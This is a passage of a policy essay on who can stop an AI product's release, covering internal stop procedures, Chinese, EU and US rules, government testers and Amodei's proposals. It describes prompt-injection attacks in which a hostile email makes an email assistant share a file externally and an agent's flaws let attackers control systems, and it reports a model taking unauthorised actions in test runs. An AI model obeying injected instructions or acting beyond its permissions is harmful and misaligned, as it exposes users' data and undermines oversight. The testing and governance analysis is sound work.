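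The strongest objection to letting many staff block a launch is that it can make responsibility for the launch unclear. If 200 people can block it and none of them does, the product manager may treat their silence as 200 approvals. After a leak, the company could blame a junior tester for not speaking up, as Havinga and colleagues warn can happen under stop-work policies. The company still needs a named person who approves the launch and answers for it, and nobody should treat staff silence as evidence that the product is safe.

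These objections are convincing against giving everyone a permanent veto, but much less so against letting anyone pause a launch briefly. The best arrangement is probably to allow such pauses and leave any longer hold to the security lead, whose veto an executive can overrule only in writing.

### A refusal procedure for the email assistant

Suppose that on the Thursday before a Monday launch, a contract tester finds that the assistant can share a file with an outside address through the company's document store. The store sends its own notification, bypassing the mail server, so the rule against outside recipients has no effect. An attacker could use a hostile email to make the assistant share the takeover file this way, without any employee's help.

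| When | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | The tester | Submits a short form with the evidence and the release criterion at stake. The release system blocks the launch at once but still lets security fixes through |
| By 7 p.m. | The security engineer on duty | Tries to repeat the attack with an invented file. If it had been a misunderstanding, the engineer and the tester could have lifted the stop together. The attack works |
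| Friday | The security lead | Keeps the launch blocked until engineers remove the sharing function and testers attack the repaired version with new emails |
| Friday afternoon | The product manager | Appeals. The manager and the tester write down the facts they agree on and where they differ |
| By Wednesday | The chief operating officer | Decides the appeal in writing, with a copy to the board's risk committee. The stop remains in force until then |

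No one whose bonus depends on the launch date, including the product manager, can lift the stop. The chief operating officer could grant an exception for a less serious flaw, with the tester's objection attached, but this one lets an outsider obtain a company document, so the company's rules should allow no exception. The officer can still approve a launch without the sharing function once the new tests pass.

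If the assistant were already live, submitting the same form would switch off sending and sharing for every user, and the person on duty would confirm that both had stopped. An anonymous form would block a launch for only 24 hours unless the security engineer could reproduce the problem, because nobody could ask the person who filed it what they had seen.

A promise is not enough to protect the tester. For the next year, a senior manager outside the product division should have to approve any decision to dismiss the tester or end their contract early, and should review any decision not to renew it. The agency that employs the tester has to agree to the same terms. If the chief operating officer lifts a stop over a tester's objection, the tester can move to other work on the same pay. The tester's confidentiality agreement should list the regulators and lawyers they may contact, so they don't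 have to work this out during a dispute.

If nobody stops a release for a year, the product may have had no serious faults, or people may have been afraid to report them. To find out which, the security lead can plant a harmless fault in a test version twice a year and tell only the chief operating officer. If nobody stops that version, the lead should ask the testers privately whether they missed the fault or saw it and kept quiet.

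## Reviews required by law, customers and outside testers

The chief operating officer could accept a 50-minute alert time at night for the email assistant because the company had set the 15-minute limit itself. If a law had set that limit, the officer could still launch the assistant, but the signed exception would be evidence that the company had knowingly broken the law.

Under an outside requirement, the security lead only has to prove that the product doesn't meet it, not that a leak would cost more than $12 million in lost sales. The product director can't object that a rival will launch first if the rival has to meet the same requirement. Managers under pressure can still argue that the rule doesn't cover their product, or choose an easy test.

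How much an outside requirement helps also depends on what it demands. A company that only has to publish its test results can still release a product that did badly. A condition of sale makes the launch unlawful until the company meets it, though the company itself often judges whether it has. Under either kind of requirement, people outside the company can block a launch only if they also have the power to stop it.

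### China's assessment and filing

China has the clearest legal gate before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. According to Mondaq, Article 17 requires a provider to conduct a security assessment if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes public chatbots. An email assistant used only within a company would normally fall outside the rules, but a version for the general public could be covered.

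The provider files its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China through the local office. A product that calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler local registration. According to the regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), providers had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026. A live product must also display the name and number of the filed model it uses. The assistant's makers could register a public version quickly if they paid to use a filed Chinese model, but they could not do so if their supplier had never filed.

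The pass marks come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the Chinese national standard in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
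|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% in each check |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data free of illegal or harmful content | Not applicable | 4,000 items of each type checked by people, and 10% of the data by software | 96% by people, 98% by software |

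The questions a model should answer cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything controversial. This is a good feature that many companies' own criteria lack. Providers must update the question banks at least monthly and reassess the model after important updates.

The 90% pass mark is lenient for a security test. It allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and a model whose true rate is 89% would pass the human check about one time in six by luck. If the email assistant followed the instructions in 10% of hostile emails, an attacker with ten independent tries would have a 65% chance of success. The standard requires providers to monitor inputs for injection attacks, but the assessor checks this by reading documents and logs. There is no pass mark for resisting an attack, so a model could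 pass every test in the table and still send the takeover file to a stranger.

Providers largely produce this evidence themselves. They had to submit their assessment reports when filing under the standard's 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both this document and the current standard. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

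Regulators have punished some companies that skipped the assessment. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes a Jiangsu company whose two websites gave users access to several large models without the required assessment. Regulators warned the company and ordered it to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. They ordered a Sichuan company to take its chat and image program offline, though that company had also failed to label AI-generated content.

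Regulators also took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. Unfiled models were only one of several targets, so this isn't a count of skipped assessments. Huawei added a check for filings to its app store during the campaign. This may matter more than the fines, because developers without a filing can't reach Huawei's customers through the store.

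Large companies are not exempt from enforcement. *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (etnet, 2026) reports that in April 2026 regulators warned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, over three products, but that case concerned labels rather than filing. The regulator's announcements list only the services that completed the process, not those it refused or sent back, so it is impossible to say how often the gate has stopped a dangerous product or how long it delays an ordinary one.

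### Conditions for selling in the European Union

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Before selling a product, a maker must assess its security risks, prepare technical documentation, declare that the product meets the act's requirements and attach the CE mark. Makers can check most products themselves, but some security-sensitive types need an outside assessor. Ordinary products don't need an authority's approval before sale, but national authorities can later order makers to fix or withdraw them. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

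The act would probably cover the email assistant if customers install it, including the remote computing it needs to work. It generally does not cover services that run only in a web browser. The act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A strict reading could keep every assistant with a known prompt injection weakness off the market. However, the requirement depends on the maker's risk assessment, so the makers could argue that the mail-server rules make the weakness unexploitable, though they would need to show the test results.

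The AI Act treats models and their uses separately. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw their models.

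A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a report on a model's risks and protections before releasing the model, and to give the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. The office may allow up to 15 more business days if it has received an interim report and believes the developer is acting in good faith. It doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. A developer under pressure could therefore finish the report on launch day, and the office could object only after customers had the model.

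High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, face stricter conditions. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system, though for most listed uses it can carry out the assessment itself. These duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but a later amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk, but it could become so if its makers sold it to rank job applicants by their emails. The product director should know this before promising that feature.

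### Duties to publish in the United States

American states have mostly chosen disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled the industry's existing practice had become law.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. It generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no official can block the model.

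New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text dropped that ban, leaving a duty to publish rather than a condition of release. Illinois has since passed SB 315. Amodei's June 2026 essay groups it with the other two as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

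These laws can still affect a launch, because skipping a test that the developer promised under SB 53 would break the law. But developers write their own frameworks, so they can promise less. Anthropic says its compliance framework for SB 53 covers hacking, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and mostly reflects practices it had followed for years. thezvi points out that this framework exists alongside the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that developers will write one document for the law and another "for real". A company that does this remains free to change the second document.

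*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, a US advocacy group that wants stronger rules, makes the more basic criticism that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A developer with weak protections could therefore comply by reporting on them thoroughly.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 doesn't fill that gap, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". An outside auditor could help a security lead by confirming a finding, but a chief executive would break no law by ignoring the auditor.

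| Requirement | What the company must show, and to whom | When | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | A security assessment, to the internet regulator | Before offering a covered service to the public | The regulator |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A risk assessment, technical documentation and declaration, available to national authorities | Before sale, from December 2027 | Usually nobody in advance, but authorities can order a withdrawal |
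| EU code of practice | A report on risks and protections, to the AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can restrict the model under the AI Act |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | A conformity assessment, usually the company's own | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | An outside assessor in some cases, and authorities after sale |
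| California's SB 53 | A framework and a report on the model, to the public | By release | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosures | From January 2027 | Nobody |
| White House accord | Internal controls, to an outside auditor | Voluntary | Nobody |

### Government testers

The US and British governments test frontier models before release, by agreement with the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does the American testing, and AISI does the British testing. In late 2024 the two jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and shared their findings with the developers before release. They called the results preliminary because their time and resources had been limited.

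CAISI later tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access in July 2025, and CAISI then attacked the released product. By OpenAI's account, the testers found two new security flaws and combined them with a prompt injection attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testing was useful, but customers already had the product, and OpenAI could well have fixed the flaws before launch if CAISI had had more time.

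Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's proposals, reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs in late July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The share of runs affected, about 8%, depends heavily on the tasks AISI chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

Neither institute can legally block a release. Their findings matter if the developer acts on them or fears what the government will do next. That fear became more reasonable in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's guide, describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary 30-day review of advanced models. The same month, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI describes the result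 as licensing in practice.

An informal request like this can delay a model faster than any of the state laws could. But developers can't prepare for a test if nobody has published its criteria, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on evidence or favoured one company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Government testers typically receive a model shortly before launch, while embedded evaluators work at the developer for months and see how it makes decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised these evaluators access similar to an employee's but, according to thezvi, haven't fully provided it.

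Secrecy can also limit what evaluators tell the public. METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. A developer with the right to approve a report can influence it without changing the text, because evaluators who want access to the next model have a reason to be tactful.

Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger terms in a framework for legislation. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer. They would see its unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and question its staff. They would publish their own view of the risk and say whether the developer's redactions were justified. The developer could generally not restrict what they published, apart from confidential details. Under these terms, Anthropic would have found it harder to justify redacting parts of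 METR's review of the company.

Under the voluntary arrangements, evaluators can try to persuade but have no vote on the release. For the email assistant, an embedded evaluator could watch the Thursday tester submit the form that blocks the launch and check that nobody quietly removed the block on Friday. If the chief operating officer overruled the testers, the evaluator could only report it. The possibility of a report still makes it harder to overrule them without giving a reason.

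### What customers can demand

Customers can't stop a company from launching a product, but they can refuse to buy it, and losing a large customer can cost the company more than a small fine. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the security chief of JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He wrote that competition had led software companies to put new features ahead of security, and asked them to put security first. He also asked for protections to be on by default and for continuing evidence that they work, since an annual compliance check soon goes out of date.

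One of Opet's examples, an AI service that organises calendars and connects directly to a company's email, closely resembles the email assistant. It could save staff time, but an attacker who broke into it would gain access to confidential data and internal messages. Opet wrote that the bank had already had to cut off some suppliers after security incidents.

In the earlier invented example, a six-week delay left the assistant's makers $6 million worse off. If customers who bring in more than $6 million in profit would refuse the less secure version, the delay becomes better for the makers too. The sales team would then be asking for the security tests to finish, and the security lead would be in a much stronger position than if they could only warn about a leak that may never happen.

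A bank that wants this leverage has to put the requirement in its purchase terms, because Opet's open letter wasn't a contract and set no test or deadline. The bank could demand the results of the direct test on the mail server, repeat the test with its own mailing lists, and pay nothing until the product passes. EU financial firms already have legal backing for part of this. Since January 2025, a law on digital resilience has required them to secure audit rights in contracts for critical technology services.

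Smaller customers usually have to accept the supplier's terms. Even a bank has less leverage over a frontier developer if only a few models can do the job, and the bank's managers may be impatient to use them. A purchase requirement also protects only the buyers who insist on it. The makers could give JPMorgan a version without document search and sell the riskier one to everyone else.

### Proposals for a power to stop

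In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wants a system modelled on aviation, in which qualified outsiders test powerful models and the government can block or reverse a release. The tests would cover biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It offers legislators several ways to enforce the tests. In one, an agency could act if:

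- the developer failed to publish the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards

The agency could then fine the developer or ban it from releasing more models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. The third condition would especially help testers inside the company, because a manager who cut an evaluation to one week to protect a launch date would give the agency grounds to stop the launch.

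Amodei's essay of 30 November went further. Mathur reports that under its proposal, regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. This is a sensible addition after the attacks during testing in 2026. Amodei also wants models to stay below set capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match.

In OpenAI's plan, by contrast, the evaluator can't block deployment, and most of the institutions the plan relies on don't yet exist, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Frontier Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Congress had not enacted such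 a power when Amodei renewed his appeal at the end of November.

#### Capture by large companies

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, and they did. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that established companies can absorb the cost of compliance and shape common standards more easily than newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, made much the same argument after the November essay, saying that incumbents write the rules and then keep newcomers out.

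The thresholds address the complaint about cost fairly well, since they would exempt a company that rents a model for an email assistant, as well as nearly every start-up. The complaint about influence remains, because the few companies covered would also have the most expertise to offer the people writing the rules. ARI therefore wants government to have the final say on standards, with developers giving advice.

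Other critics fear the opposite form of capture, in which industry gets rules too weak to matter. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) cite Washington state's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported and which provided for optional audits when many campaigners wanted a ban on police use. The three were writing about an earlier Amodei article that called for transparency, and worried that a weak federal law would stop states from passing stronger ones. Amodei's 2026 proposals partly meet this objection. They include a power to block, leave states free to go further in most areas, and don't protect a company from lawsuits merely because it complied. Congress could still remove those parts and pass the rest.

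#### Delay

A compulsory review takes time. Amodei writes in his essay that drug approvals in the US and Europe typically take seven to eight years, and that AI could overwhelm the agencies with new drugs. He wants faster approval for AI's products but closer control of AI itself because, he argues, the models pose new dangers that nobody has experience with. The distinction is reasonable, but an agency reviewing frontier models could develop the same backlog.

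A legal deadline for each decision would help, but legislators would have to choose what happens if the agency misses it. If the model could then be released, an understaffed agency would approve dangerous models by default, but if it had to wait, the launch date would depend on the agency's staffing. Allowing a short extension when evaluators show they need a particular test seems the least bad compromise, and it resembles the brief stop that any employee could call on the email assistant.

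Freedom Bunker adds that an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, which have released powerful models almost every month. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months, so a review of a few weeks would not use it up. He also supports tighter controls on chip exports to slow Chinese developers. But repeated delays could add up, and Amodei's proposal depends on his own estimate of the lead.

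#### Weak expertise in government

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that people may understand a technology's effects only when it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic's framework adds that a mature industry of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. It proposes setting standards for evaluators, paying them from pooled or public funds, and perhaps assigning them to developers at random so that companies can't choose the most lenient. ARI thinks government has to do the evaluations first, because private evaluators will take time to develop. To do so, government would need to compete with the laboratories for staff.

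Le Pogam raises a different worry, that Amodei writes for pages about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair to the June proposals, which include several possible limits on the agency, such as making it go to court before imposing a penalty, treating equally capable models alike and giving developers a fast appeal. Under another option, the agency could act only on the four grounds above, not on its own judgement of the risk.

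That last limit would prevent an official from blocking a model for political reasons, but it would also leave the agency no grounds to stop a release if its own staff found a danger that both the developer and its evaluator had missed. ARI would let the government act whenever the private evaluators fail. ARI's rule seems better for imminent and catastrophic dangers, provided a court reviews each order within days.

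Some politicians think this approach doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. With a ban, regulators wouldn't have to judge each release, but someone would still have to test a model to decide whether the ban covered it.
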